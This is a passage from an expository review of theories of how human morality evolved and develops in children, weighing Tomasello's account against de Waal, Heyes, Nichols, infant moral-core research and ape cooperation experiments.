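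Peacemaking raises a similar doubt. Chimpanzees sometimes break up others' fights, particularly ones that might escalate, and de Waal saw this as concern for the community. Tomasello and colleagues reply that the animal that intervenes may only want to end a fight that endangers it, and that it does not single out a wrongdoer to punish. Van Schaik and colleagues know of no reports that bystanders among monkeys or apes react when one animal fails to help another that has just groomed it. If bystanders really are indifferent to such failures, then monkeys and apes have much of what sustains a friendship, but little of what would make its standards apply to everyone.

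### Where the predictions differ

Researchers can test some of these disagreements by watching how animals respond to the way others are treated. If de Waal is right that the main parts of morality are already present in apes, an ape should sometimes object when one companion cheats another, at least when objecting is safe. Tomasello expects an ape to get angry only when it loses something itself. He also expects that when a partner abandons a joint task, an ape will look for another way to get the food, while a child will try to bring the partner back.

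The child-care hypothesis predicts that marmosets will resemble children more than chimpanzees do in offering food and responding to need. Tomasello can accept this, but he predicts that marmosets will do badly on tasks that require them to form a joint goal or swap roles. Their failure would not decide between the two accounts, because marmosets also have much smaller brains than apes. Tomasello and Marshall make opposite predictions about toddlers' views of parental duty, so testing those views would be more informative. If children understand this duty before they understand commitments between partners, obligation is more likely to have begun in care than in collaboration.

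The partner-market theory and Tomasello's account of joint commitment differ on how children should share rewards and treat a partner they leave. Suppose two children do equal work for a pile of sweets, either by pulling one board together or by pulling separate boards. Their contributions are the same in both cases, so the market theory gives no obvious reason for them to share differently. Tomasello predicts more equal sharing when they have worked together. He also predicts that a child who leaves for a better partner will feel she owes the first one an explanation, even if nobody else will find out. Under the market theory, she has reason to explain herself only if leaving abruptly could harm her reputation.

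If children learn fairness mainly from their culture, the way they share after joint work should follow the views of local adults from the time they start to learn norms. Where adults attach no special importance to having worked together, children shouldn't either. Tomasello expects children in every society to start giving weight to joint work at about three, and to vary only later. The experiment in eight societies does not test these predictions against each other, because its youngest participants were about four and the partners had not worked together. A decisive test would compare two- and three-year-olds from societies that differ in how adults think the results of shared work should be divided.

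## Other accounts of how a child comes to have a morality

A three-year-old who splits her sweets with a playmate may have inherited a tendency to share. She may be repeating what adults have praised, or applying a standard she has worked out for herself. Theories about our ancestors do not settle which explanation is right, because natural selection could have favoured sharing itself or just an ability to learn from others. Tomasello thinks children become capable of new kinds of relationship as they mature, and then learn from those relationships. Other researchers put more weight on what adults pass on, on abilities that appear in early infancy, or on children's own reasoning.

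### Learning from people and learning about them

In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes between nature, nurture and culture. Nature is the information in a child's genes, and nurture is what the child learns from direct experience of the world. Culture is information that passes from one generation to the next through social interaction. For instance, West African children learn from adults how to remove the poison from bitter manioc by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it. A child who tried to discover this method alone would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning before finding it.

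Heyes proposed that language, imitation and the ability to understand other minds are "cognitive gadgets", mental abilities that children build through social interaction from older, genetically inherited parts. Cultural selection improves these gadgets over generations, as people pass on some versions more than others. Heyes then tried to find out whether morality is a gadget too, but reports that she has not yet succeeded. If it is, cultural selection could have made it good at supporting cooperation without much genetic change.

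The answer depends on how much children learn from other people, rather than merely about them. Children learn to recognise faces by looking at them, and would learn just as well among people whose brain injuries kept them from recognising faces normally. But no child could learn to read aloud by listening to people who cannot read. Learning to read counts as learning from others because children get the skill from people who already have it.

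Heyes applies this test to Hindu children who bow to their elders. One child's parents might gently push her into position and explain that bowing shows respect, so she learns the norm from them. Another child might only watch. She might guess that people bow to anyone bigger, then see a man bow to someone smaller and guess again. She would learn as much by watching people who bow out of habit, so she is mostly learning about others.

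Suppose a child bows to a tall playmate and the adults look displeased. They react this way because they accept the norm she has broken, so she learns it from them although nobody meant to teach her. Heyes describes norms as "leaking" out of people in such reactions. People can also teach norms unintentionally through speech. When the psychologists Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes had parents talk through a picture book with their four-year-olds, the parents were as likely to say that characters should help outsiders as members of their own group. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of the same group deserved help, probably without noticing.

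Mark Ho and colleagues suggested that children have to interpret praise as a message about the value of what they did, because rewards alone may be too crude to produce lasting moral habits. For example, a girl who shares her toys because her father praises her might stop when he leaves the room. Heyes doubts that young children need to interpret praise this way. Rats and pigeons rewarded only some of the time keep working longer after the rewards stop, and they come to like events that regularly accompany a reward. Similarly, a father who is often out of the room rewards his daughter only some of the time, and her playmates' delight regularly accompanies his praise. Other adults will also smile at her for sharing.

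Heyes accepts that a habit of sharing is not the same as a general norm of sharing, which may require more sophisticated learning. This matters for the comparison with Tomasello because a pigeon can persist in a habit without apologizing or feeling that it deserves blame. Simple rewards could explain much of what young children do without yet explaining why they feel obliged to do it.

### How much is innate?

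Heyes accuses moral psychologists of a bias towards innate explanations. For example, Tomasello relies on evidence that one-year-olds help strangers and that three-year-olds share equally after a joint task. Researchers have taken both findings as signs of inherited tendencies, but Heyes objects that they did not consider how children could have learned to behave this way. Even a baby half an hour old might cry when it hears another baby cry because it has already connected the sound of its own crying with distress.

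Heyes argues that to show an ability is innate, researchers need evidence that it varies with particular genes and not with experience. They should also look for what the linguist Noam Chomsky called "poverty of the stimulus", meaning that a child's surroundings do not contain enough information for the child to learn the ability. Researchers who think an ability is learned, as Heyes does, need evidence too, because a child who could have learned something may not have done so. She therefore wants fewer models of what learning could achieve and more observation of what children experience at home.

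*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) discusses the idea, shared by Henrich and Muthukrishna, that humans evolved a special readiness to learn norms. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich gave this idea its standard form in 2006. In their model, children get the content of their norms from their culture, but the mechanisms for learning and following them are innate. One mechanism detects that a norm exists and works out its content. Another stores the norm, motivates people to obey it and makes them want to punish those who don't.

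Heyes's first objection is that the model defines norms as rules. This definition either assumes that a rule in the mind is something like a sentence, which research is supposed to investigate, or relies on a kind of rule that nobody has explained. She prefers to start from the behaviour of complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them.

She attributes this behaviour to two kinds of mental process. Some are implicit, such as learning from reward. Humans inherit these genetically, share them with many other species and use them for many purposes. Others are explicit and specialised for norms, and children construct them in social interaction from their abilities to reason and to think about minds.

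The two theories differ over what adults contribute. If a community stopped commenting on right and wrong for a generation, then according to Sripada and Stich, its children would lack the old rules but could still learn new ones, because their capacity to learn rules would be intact. If Heyes is right, the children would also lack part of the ability to grasp a rule. They would learn that hitting makes people cry and hit back, but not that it is wrong, because nobody would have told them so.

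### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Children who learn rules from others still have to infer them from little evidence. An adult who shouts "Don't!" seldom explains how far the rule extends. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) point out that learners often see only one or two violations, and that nobody lists the cases a rule does not cover. Children learn the word "dog" under similar conditions, without anyone showing them everything that is not a dog.

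The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses general methods of statistical inference to explain how a child comes to have a morality. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, borrows the "size principle" from research on word learning. When two hypotheses both fit the evidence, the evidence favours the one that allows fewer possibilities, because the same observations would be more of a coincidence if the broader one were true.

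Suppose that a girl in a park is trying to work out a rule about litter. A narrow rule would forbid four kinds of act, all of them ways of dropping litter. A broad rule would forbid eight, these four and four ways of leaving other people's litter on the ground. She sees adults tell off three people, each for dropping something. If every kind of forbidden act is equally likely to turn up, the probability of each observation is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. For all three together, the comparison is

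(1/4)³ : (1/8)³ = 1/64 : 1/512 = 8 : 1

If she began with no preference, she should now be about 89 per cent confident in the narrow rule. Another telling-off of the same kind would raise the odds to 16 to 1. But if the adults scolded one person for walking past someone else's litter, she would have to give up the narrow rule at once.

The litter example reflects a common moral distinction between causing something and allowing it. Many people think it is wrong to cause certain harms but not always wrong to let them happen. Some researchers attribute this distinction to emotional reactions, and others to an innate "moral grammar" like the innate grammar Chomsky proposed for language. In *Rational rules*, Nichols argues that people can learn the distinction statistically and can also learn to expect new rules to follow it.

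This expectation helps explain why people sometimes need only one example. In the park, a single telling-off gives odds of only 2 to 1, yet participants in the earlier work concluded from one violation that a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. An innate bias could be responsible. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) proposes instead that people have already learned many rules of this type and expect the next one to be similar. If the girl has found that nine rules in ten concern only what people do, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a new rule does too, and one telling-off raises them to 18 to 1.

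The calculation assumes she sees a fair sample of the forbidden acts. Adults may notice someone dropping a wrapper more easily than someone walking past one. In that case, the lack of other scoldings is much weaker evidence about what the rule covers.

Partington and colleagues extend the argument to whom a rule binds. If a child meets two unfamiliar groups, the Glerks and the Hibbles, and sees only Glerks getting into trouble, she has reason to think that the rule applies only to Glerks, because a rule for Glerks covers fewer people than a rule for everyone. Other psychologists have proposed that children automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group. On the statistical account, knowing that two groups exist is not enough to make a child limit a rule to one of them, and a child who sees members of both corrected should infer a rule for both. Children could therefore acquire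 norms that bind only one group without a tribal instinct.

To learn in this way, a child needs a reasonable sample of violations and some sign that people disapprove of them, but she does not have to take part in anything herself. She must also already have the candidate rules in mind and understand that "Don't!" expresses more than one adult's annoyance. She does not get this understanding from statistics alone, and Tomasello thinks that children cannot have it until about age three.

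It is also uncertain how much moral instruction young children receive. Partington and colleagues say that explicit instruction is rare, and cite a study of parents' conversations with their children. Heyes objects that other researchers have dismissed instruction because of that same study, which involved two children. If most parents explain more than the study suggests, children have less of morality to infer for themselves.

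### A moral core in infancy

Some developmental psychologists think that infants begin to make moral evaluations before instruction or statistical learning could have had much effect. Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, propose that infants have primitive abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant acts, and that these abilities do not rely wholly on learning. They compare this "moral core" to the basic understanding of objects, numbers and space that many researchers attribute to infants. On their account, the core is rudimentary but helps children learn the rest of morality quickly.

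The claim is based on experiments in which infants watch puppets, cartoon figures or people treat one another well or badly. According to Woo and colleagues, infants prefer those who help to those who hinder, and those who protect a victim to those who stand by. They also avoid characters who hurt others. They make these judgements as onlookers, without gaining or losing anything.

By about eight to ten months, infants reportedly also care about intentions. They prefer someone who tried but failed to help over someone who tried but failed to get in the way. Woo and colleagues regard this as evidence against simpler explanations, such as infants liking figures that move in the same direction as others.

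Fairness seems to develop differently from responses to help and harm. Infants expect people to divide things equally, but most of the evidence that they prefer fair dividers comes from the second year. They prefer helpers early, but do not seem to expect people to be helpful. Woo and colleagues suggest that the moral core may handle fairness differently from help and harm.

The main reason to think these preferences are not learned is that they appear so early. Probably no one has taught a six-month-old that helping is good, but by that age a baby has often wanted something and been helped or met an obstacle, and she might extend these experiences to other people. Woo and colleagues accept this, so they give special weight to signs of the same preference at three months, when infants cannot yet reach for objects and have seen much less. They conclude that experience could be the whole explanation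 but probably isn't.

They also suggest why such an early ability might have evolved. Babies depend on several people for food, protection and knowledge, so they could benefit from telling who is likely to cooperate. This resembles Hrdy's argument about infants with many carers. Yet a three-month-old cannot choose her carers, and Woo and colleagues concede that very young children arguably have little use for a moral sense as long as the adults around them have one.

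If humans are born with a moral core, the girl in a community that never comments on right and wrong would still prefer helpers from the start. She would need other people to develop this preference into a morality, but she would have the preference without them. Heyes would first ask whether a baby could learn such a preference in three months.

The thesis also reverses part of Tomasello's order, in which children deal with partners before they judge strangers as members of a group. He could treat the preference for helpers as an early form of partner choice, which chimpanzees also show to some extent and which need not involve any idea of what people ought to do. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* similarly distinguishes preferring or expecting something from feeling that it is obligatory, and adds that obligation is very hard to assess in infants.

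Rhodes made a related challenge in her comment on Tomasello's 2020 article. She called his account "inside-out" because in it children first feel obliged to their own partners and then extend this feeling to groups. She favours an "outside-in" account, in which children learn what group members owe one another by observing groups from the outside. Tomasello thought it plausible that both processes operate in parallel, but he doubted that an infant's expectations about shapes on a screen develop into a three-year-old's judgements about what people must do.

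### Morality and convention

In Tomasello's account, moral norms differ from conventions because they draw on sympathy and fairness. Elliot Turiel and other psychologists, including Judith Smetana, Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl, instead emphasise whether a rule depends on authority, and argue that children grasp the difference early. Conventions depend on what an authority or group has decided, so a school could allow pupils to wear pyjamas. Moral rules protect people's welfare, rights and fair treatment. Hitting someone would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, because it would hurt just as much.

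Piaget and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children confuse what is right with what authorities or groups demand. But Killen and Dahl, in *The Moral Obligations of Conflict and Resistance*, report 40 years of later research showing that children distinguish the two by about age three.

In this tradition, children construct their morality by thinking about what happens to them and to others. For example, a toddler grabs a toy, its owner cries, and a parent asks how the other child must feel. The parent's question helps, but the toddler can see for herself that grabbing upsets people, so in Heyes's terms she is learning partly from people and partly about them.

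Killen and Dahl consider conflict especially important. Young children argue with parents, siblings and friends about which clothes to wear, who owns a toy and whether it is all right to hit back. In such an argument, a child faces claims that oppose her own and has to decide which are justified. A child who only heard adults state rules could learn which acts they condemn, but she would get little practice in deciding whether the adults were right.

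Killen and Dahl also cite a study in which children who were considerate during a quarrel tended to get on peacefully afterwards. They infer that cooperation often grows out of conflict. But these children may already have been cooperative and handled the quarrels better for that reason.

Children may distinguish morality from convention without having reasoned their way to the distinction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers think that people often judge by gut feeling, and that matters seem "moral" when the feelings are strong. Children could also learn the distinction from adults' reactions, as Heyes's account would suggest, if parents look far more upset when a child bruises someone than when she breaks a rule about pyjamas. The distinction is still a problem for accounts that trace morality to a child's identification with her group.

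### Can a morality of cooperation oppose the group?

Killen and Dahl raise this difficulty against Tomasello. In the abstract of their comment (2020), they write that moral judgements are "not solely determined by what your group thinks" and often apply to members of other groups. Tomasello had said that people conform to their group because they would otherwise lose their identity in it. Killen and Dahl ask how such people could ever reject a group's norm as unjust, as civil rights movements have done and as a soldier does when he or she refuses an order to massacre civilians.

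They accept that cooperation is fundamental to moral development. But children also reject rules that would hurt someone or deny a person what they deserve, even though they know that defying a group can lead to exclusion. Killen argued in 2018 that groups can cooperate for their own benefit in ways that are unjust to others, so challenging such groups takes independent thinking. She also holds that morality changes fundamentally after age five, as children come to understand rights and equality and to challenge injustice.

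Killen and Dahl argue that moral obligations must be separate from group norms, because otherwise the two could not conflict. But conflict alone doesn't show this, because a family's norms can conflict with a school's, and a child who belongs to both will feel the conflict even if she has no standard beyond theirs. To support the argument, researchers need cases in which a child objects because someone is being harmed or cheated, and not because another of her groups has a different rule.

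Tomasello replied that he agreed "wholeheartedly" about the importance of such conflicts, although he had not emphasised it. In his 2016 book, he had written that the norms of a group sometimes conflict or fail to fit a case, and individuals then have to decide on principle which obligation comes first. They construct a moral identity by making these decisions and taking responsibility for them. He also told Darwall that the group in his theory had always included "everyone who would be one of us", not just actual people, so a dissenter could appeal to what the group ought to be.

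This answer works well when a group's values are inconsistent, but it is less helpful when all of a person's groups agree on a harmful norm and none of their shared values counts against it. Tomasello would have to rely on sympathy and fairness, which in his account are older than any group norm. Killen and Dahl also need a concern for others that does not depend on the group's opinion. They and Tomasello therefore disagree mainly about whether children acquire this concern by working with partners or by reasoning about conflicts.

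Tomasello and his critics Killen and Dahl disagree more about outsiders. Killen and Dahl say that young children recognise obligations to people in other groups, even if they judge some offences against their own group more severely. They add that, when there is no obvious threat, children seek out other children regardless of group. Tomasello's reply deals mainly with conflicts inside a culture, and he still doubts that people could feel obliged to anyone they do not count as one of "us".

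Children's experience may determine whom they think they have obligations to. If parents mention fairness mainly when members of their own group need help, as in the conversations Chalik and Rhodes studied, a child could reasonably conclude that she owes fairness only to that group. If adults object just as strongly when someone cheats an outsider, the same reasoning would lead her to conclude that she owes fairness to outsiders too. According to Killen and Dahl, she could also reach that conclusion without adults, by seeing that the outsider is hurt in the same way.

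## Do other apes cooperate without commitment or fairness?

Tomasello's account depends on humans differing from other apes in commitment and fairness. If chimpanzees already held their partners to a shared task and divided food by who had earned it, those habits could not have begun with early humans who foraged together, and de Waal would be right about fairness as well as sympathy. Most of the evidence for a difference comes from experiments on captive apes, many of them from Tomasello's own laboratory. Other researchers, and sometimes his own colleagues, have found apes doing more than his account predicts.

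### Pulling in food together

In one common task, food lies on an out-of-reach platform that moves only if two animals pull at the same time. According to Tomasello and colleagues, pairs of chimpanzees often succeeded when each had a pile of food in front of it. When there was a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, the subordinate lost interest, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Three-year-old children worked together readily in both cases.

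Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), in *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, found that cooperation on a rope task depended mainly on how well the partners tolerated each other. Pairs who shared food easily outside the test also cooperated spontaneously, while less tolerant pairs were unlikely to. Chimpanzees that had already succeeded stopped cooperating when they got a less tolerant partner, even if the food was spread out and easy to divide. These chimpanzees could do the task, but they had no way to assure a wary partner that it would get its share.

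Chimpanzees seem to know when they need help. Scientific American's *Studies Show Chimps to Be Collaborative and Altruistic* describes an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda in which a chimpanzee had to pull both ends of a rope threaded through loops on a food tray, because pulling only one end drew the rope out. The chimpanzee could unlock a door to let in a partner. Those that could manage alone did so, and those that needed a partner waited for one or opened the door.

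Animals can succeed at such tasks by following very simple rules. The experimental paper *Pet dogs prefer to work alone* points out that an animal could learn to pull whenever a partner is close by. Hyenas and elephants also wait for a partner before pulling, according to *Ape duos and trios*. It is harder to explain in this way why a chimpanzee opens a door only when the task requires two, but this behavior shows only that the chimpanzee regards its partner as useful.

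Tomasello and colleagues add that chimpanzees mostly choose to work alone rather than with a partner, whereas children mostly choose the partner. The evidence on chimpanzees is mixed. Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011) report a preference for solo work in the title of their paper, but *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* reports that chimpanzees choose each option equally often when the rewards are the same. In one experiment described by the student magazine BlueSci (2011), chimpanzees chose to collaborate 58 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance, while children did so 78 per cent of the time. Indifference is enough for Tomasello's purpose, since it still means that joint work holds no special attraction for chimpanzees, though not that they avoid it.

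*Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task* (Hare, Melis and colleagues, 2007) attributed the bonobos' greater success to their tolerance around food. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023) repeated the comparison with different bonobos and chimpanzees. Their bonobos also cooperated more than the chimpanzees when one animal could monopolise the food, but the two species ate side by side to a similar degree. Tolerance between partners may still matter within a group of chimpanzees, but it now explains the difference between the species less well. This weakens the suggestion that greater tolerance first led human ancestors towards sharing.

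### Going for the stag without asking

Researchers in Tomasello's laboratory turned the Stag Hunt into a task for chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee was eating a modest food at its own box when a much better food appeared at the other end of the room. It took two chimpanzees to get the better food, and each lost the food in its box if it left. Both partners went for the better food in 91 per cent of trials, and they hardly looked at each other or communicated before setting off. Tomasello and colleagues described this as blind optimism and contrasted it with humans, who first make sure that their partner will cooperate.

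The contrast disappears when children play the same game. In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game* (2014), Duguid, Wyman and colleagues gave it to 20 pairs of four-year-olds, who succeeded in about 96 per cent of trials and also said very little before they moved. When the safe food is worth little and each player can see or hear what the other does, neither species has much reason to ask first, so one player goes and the other follows.

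Duguid and colleagues then made the game riskier. They improved the safe food, removed the sounds that announced the better food, and hid the partners from each other in half of the trials. Ten chimpanzees, eight of whom had played before, formed 20 pairs and completed 480 trials. The chimpanzees left the safe food only 69 per cent of the time, and the pairs succeeded in 53 per cent of trials. In another 32 per cent, one partner went for the better food and the other stayed.

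These figures are only slightly better than the animals would have achieved by deciding separately. Two chimpanzees that each leave with probability 0.69, regardless of what the other does, both leave in

0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 48 per cent

of trials, and exactly one of them leaves in

2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 43 per cent.

The small improvement might come from the trials in which a follower could see the leader, or from differences between bold and cautious pairs. The animals' caution was reasonable, because if a partner comes 69 per cent of the time, the stag is the better choice only when the hare is worth less than 69 per cent as much.

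No chimpanzee communicated before deciding in either game, though some clapped or called once they had reached the better food and were waiting. The chimpanzees looked up from their own food more often in the riskier game (32 per cent of cases) than in the other (6 per cent). They looked up no more often when the partner was visible than when it was hidden, so they may have been checking that the banana was still there. Children playing a similar riskier game succeeded in 85 per cent of trials. In nearly half of the trials, one child spoke before either had moved, typically to say that the food had arrived.

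Language gave the children an advantage, since a four-year-old can say "the balls are there" and a chimpanzee can't. In earlier versions of the task that used tokens, adult humans also struggled until the experimenters let them talk. However, those adults did not know the payoffs beforehand, so it is unclear how much of their trouble was with coordination.

Chimpanzees can guide a partner. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review critical of Tomasello's theory, cites an experiment at a sanctuary in which one chimpanzee could see where some tools lay and its partner had the boxes of food that the tools would open. The pairs quickly developed a way of communicating that solved the problem. But such cases seem to be uncommon. Voinov, Call and colleagues (2020), who studied five pairs of chimpanzees in a turn-taking game on two touchscreens, described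 evidence of communication in coordination problems as scarce. So apes probably differ from humans less in whether they can inform a partner than in whether they think to do it before taking a risk together.

Chimpanzees also coordinate when their interests partly conflict. In a snowdrift game, each player prefers to leave the work to the other but would do it alone rather than go without. *Chimpanzees coordinate in a snowdrift game (2016)* reports that chimpanzees waited longer to act when the weight they had to pull for food was heavy. Cooperation tended to increase over the sessions, while the work became more unequal, with one partner doing more of the pulling. A theory of cooperation without fairness would predict this pattern.

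### Does a chimpanzee care what its partner gets?

Joan Silk and Keith Jensen each led experiments in which a chimpanzee could pull in food either for itself alone or for both itself and a companion. According to Tomasello and colleagues, the chimpanzees did not care which they chose, even though feeding the companion took nothing from them. Two-year-old children in a similar test more often chose the option that fed both.

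Jensen and two colleagues also had chimpanzees play an ultimatum game, and the chimpanzees seemed not to consider what the other player needed or expected. This is weaker evidence about fairness than it may seem, because a chimpanzee that expects its partner to accept any food has no reason to offer more than the minimum, and neither does a calculating human. The game tests a proposer's fairness only if unfair offers might be rejected or if the proposer gives more than it has to.

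Chimpanzees look much kinder when someone is visibly struggling. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Two people fought over a stick, and the winner put it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the loser could not. In some trials the loser reached for the stick, and in others he only looked at it. He sometimes held a piece of banana to give in exchange.

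The chimpanzees handed over the stick more often when the person reached for it, and the banana made no difference. Of the 18 who saw someone reach, 12 helped at least once, compared with 16 of 18 infants in a matching test. The infants were quicker, giving 77 per cent of their help in the first half-minute, before the adult called them by name, while the chimpanzees gave 47 per cent of theirs.

Chimpanzees that had helped once also climbed 2.5 metres to fetch the stick, without any reward. But by then they brought it just as often when the person did not reach for it. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees had learned that he wanted the stick. The chimpanzees could simply have got into the habit of handing over sticks, and Warneken and colleagues accept that humans might have rewarded such behaviour in the past.

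Their third experiment avoids this problem, because the task was new and the one needing help was another chimpanzee. That chimpanzee could not open a door to a room with food unless a companion released a chain. None of the nine potential helpers were related to it. They released the chain 67 per cent of the time in the first two trials and 89 per cent in the last two. When the food was behind a different door, so that releasing the chain would not help, the rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent. The helpers did not beg for a share afterwards.

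Jensen, Claudio Tennie and Josep Call suspected that chimpanzees in such tests are interested in the equipment and help by accident. In their experiment, one group of chimpanzees could pull out a peg that gave another chimpanzee access to food, while a second group could pull out a peg that blocked its access. The two groups pulled the peg equally often, and both lost interest.

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, replied that the animals probably did not understand the device. The nuts also fell into a trough that the helper could not see into, so it might not have known that its companion needed anything. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, answered that the first objection does not apply to their second experiment, in which the chimpanzees had learned beforehand how the device worked.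 Melis and colleagues regard only the six animals that had to pull the peg in order to help as a valid test. That is a small sample, but these animals knew how to release food for a companion and rarely did.

Melis and colleagues also combined six earlier studies to measure how much it matters that the recipient signals a need. They found an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But that average needs some care. The studies had 89 subjects between them only if one counts the 18 chimpanzees who climbed for the stick twice, since they had already taken part in the first test. In addition, 77 of the 89 came from Ngamba Island, and in 57 cases the recipient was a human. For the three studies in which a chimpanzee needed the help, the average is

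(9 × 0.76 + 9 × 0.46 + 14 × 0.72) / 32 ≈ 0.66.

Testing apes with people therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, though the evidence still comes from few animals and mostly from one place.

Chimpanzees help much more reliably when asked. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* (Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, 2009), two chimpanzees in neighbouring booths each had the tool the other needed, a stick or a straw. A later study found that a chimpanzee would choose the tool that suited its partner's situation, which interest in the equipment alone cannot explain.

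Tomasello and colleagues say that chimpanzees help others get food only if they cannot get it themselves. Bonobos may be more generous with food. Krupenye et al. (2018) found that bonobos voluntarily hand it to others, while chimpanzees more readily hand over objects. Handing over a spare tool on request does not show a sense of fairness, even in a human, so strong evidence that apes help others would not undermine the larger part of Tomasello's claim.

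### Who gets the meat after a hunt

The best natural test of fairness in chimpanzees is how they share the meat after hunting a monkey. Christophe Boesch, who studied the chimpanzees of the Taï Forest, described their hunts in human terms, with a driver, blockers and an ambusher. He also found that chimpanzees who took part in the hunt got more meat than bystanders or latecomers. This looks like a rule that those who do the work should be rewarded.

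Tomasello and colleagues interpret the same data as showing that shares depend on who is nearest when the monkey dies. The captor gets the most, those close by get the next largest share, and later arrivals get what is left. On this reading, bystanders got more than latecomers because they were closer to the kill, though neither group had hunted. Apart from the captor, the hunter who best predicts where the monkey will flee gets the most meat, but such hunters tend to be near the kill and are often older animals, who command more meat anyway.

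This reading shows that position matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of taking part in the hunt. Hunters usually end up close to the kill, so the two explanations predict much the same distribution of meat. Their predictions differ when a hunter is left far from the carcass while an idle animal sits next to it. If the hunter still gets more, after allowing for age, rank and friendship with the captor, participation has some effect. The Taï chimpanzees may also have a custom that is missing at Gombe, where bystanders get more meat than hunters.

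An experiment can more easily separate the effect of being close to the food from the effect of having worked for it. Melis, Schneider and Tomasello (2011) varied whether two captive chimpanzees had worked together for their food and how close each was to the food when it arrived. The chimpanzees shared the same way whether or not they had collaborated. Three-year-old children, by contrast, share more equally after working together.

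That is the clearest evidence for a difference in fairness, but it comes from captivity, where keepers feed a chimpanzee whether or not its partner ever cooperates again. A wild male who refuses to share meat with a good hunter may lose that hunter's help on the next hunt. He appears to need the help, since males travelling alone almost never start a chase. If wild chimpanzees share meat with hunters to keep them as partners, their behaviour would be closer to the market theory's account of fairness than to Tomasello's.

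Boesch himself asked why so many individuals cheat and why hunters accept them so readily. Chimpanzees retaliate against an animal that harms them directly, but in an experiment led by Katrin Riedl, they did not punish one that had harmed another chimpanzee. This matters to whether animals have norms, because a norm gives onlookers as well as victims a reason to object. The uproar among wild primates when a male attacks an infant is the best reason to think that onlookers sometimes do object. But the infant's relatives have a stake in its survival, and others may fear for themselves.

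### Bringing a partner back

Commitment is the hardest part of the contrast to test. When an adult suddenly stops playing a joint game, 18-month-old infants try to get the adult to continue. Chimpanzees raised by humans did not do this in the experiment that Tomasello and colleagues cite. The chimpanzees also lost interest in a shared task once they had their own reward, and when they swapped roles, they seemed to have learned little from watching their partner.

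The finding about interrupted games no longer looks general. According to *Empirical challenges*, researchers have now seen every species of great ape try to re-engage a reluctant partner. Some of these attempts were in games with humans, but chimpanzees and bonobos have also tried to re-engage their own kind during grooming and play. Tests with human partners might have made apes look less committed than they are, since an unfamiliar game with a person is unlike a chimpanzee's normal social life.

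The review also applies Tomasello's own standard to apes. In his theory, a child who looks at her partner and gestures after an interruption shows that she understands their roles and joint commitment. The same behaviour should then count as evidence of that understanding in an ape, or else the infant study does not establish commitment in children either.

I think the second conclusion is nearer the truth.

 

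An ape that nudges a companion who has stopped grooming it may only want more grooming. In play and grooming, the animal can get what it wants only from its partner, so bringing the partner back is the most direct way to get it. The same is true of an infant who wants to keep playing. MacLean and Hare (2013), in *Spontaneous triadic engagement in bonobos*, wrote that it was still unknown how much shared intentions drive chimpanzees' cooperation. Evidence of re-engagement alone cannot answer that question.

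The best-supported difference between humans and other apes is in what partners do before a risky joint effort. In the harder Stag Hunt, chimpanzees did not communicate first, even though many had long experience of the task and cooperation was failing. There is also good evidence that captive chimpanzees are indifferent to who worked for the food, but the evidence from the wild is weaker. The claims that apes do not help, or never try to restart an interaction that has broken off, are too strong.

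To test commitment itself, researchers would have to make the deserting partner replaceable. Suppose two apes are working together for food when one stops, in some trials because a door blocks it and in others because it leaves for something better. An equally skilled and familiar partner is waiting next door. An ape that only wants the food should turn to whichever partner is quicker to reach, regardless of why the first one stopped. An ape with some sense of commitment should return to the first partner more often, and should object more when that partner leaves by choice than when a door blocks it, even if switching partners leaves the ape no worse off.

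The same apes should also be tested with a companion who had only worked alongside them, because they might return to the first partner out of friendship rather than commitment. The apes would have to come from several groups and include bonobos, and the children compared with them should be too young to argue their case. If apes treated desertion differently under these conditions, Tomasello would have to accept that commitment began before the human lineage did, and that dependence on partners for food could at most have strengthened it.

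## Does working together make children fair and committed?

If human fairness began with partners dividing a carcass, as Tomasello proposes, working together should bring it out even in children who have had little time to learn about justice. His account predicts that young children will share more evenly and feel more committed to each other after working together than after only being side by side, even if no adult tells them to.

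Almost all the evidence comes from short experiments. These can show that joint work prompts a child to share that day, but they cannot establish the larger claim that children become fair through years of doing things with others.

### Helping without being asked

Picking up a stranger's clothespin was one of ten tasks in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006). Each of the 24 infants, all 18 months old, saw five tasks with the adult in difficulty and the other five in a control version where nothing was wrong. In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult needed help.

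Some of these tasks required more than picking things up. In one, a spoon fell through a hole in a box and the adult tried to reach it but could not, unaware that the box had a flap at the side. Infants opened the flap for him. Across the tasks, they acted within about five seconds on average, and 84 per cent of the helping came before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. He never praised or rewarded them.

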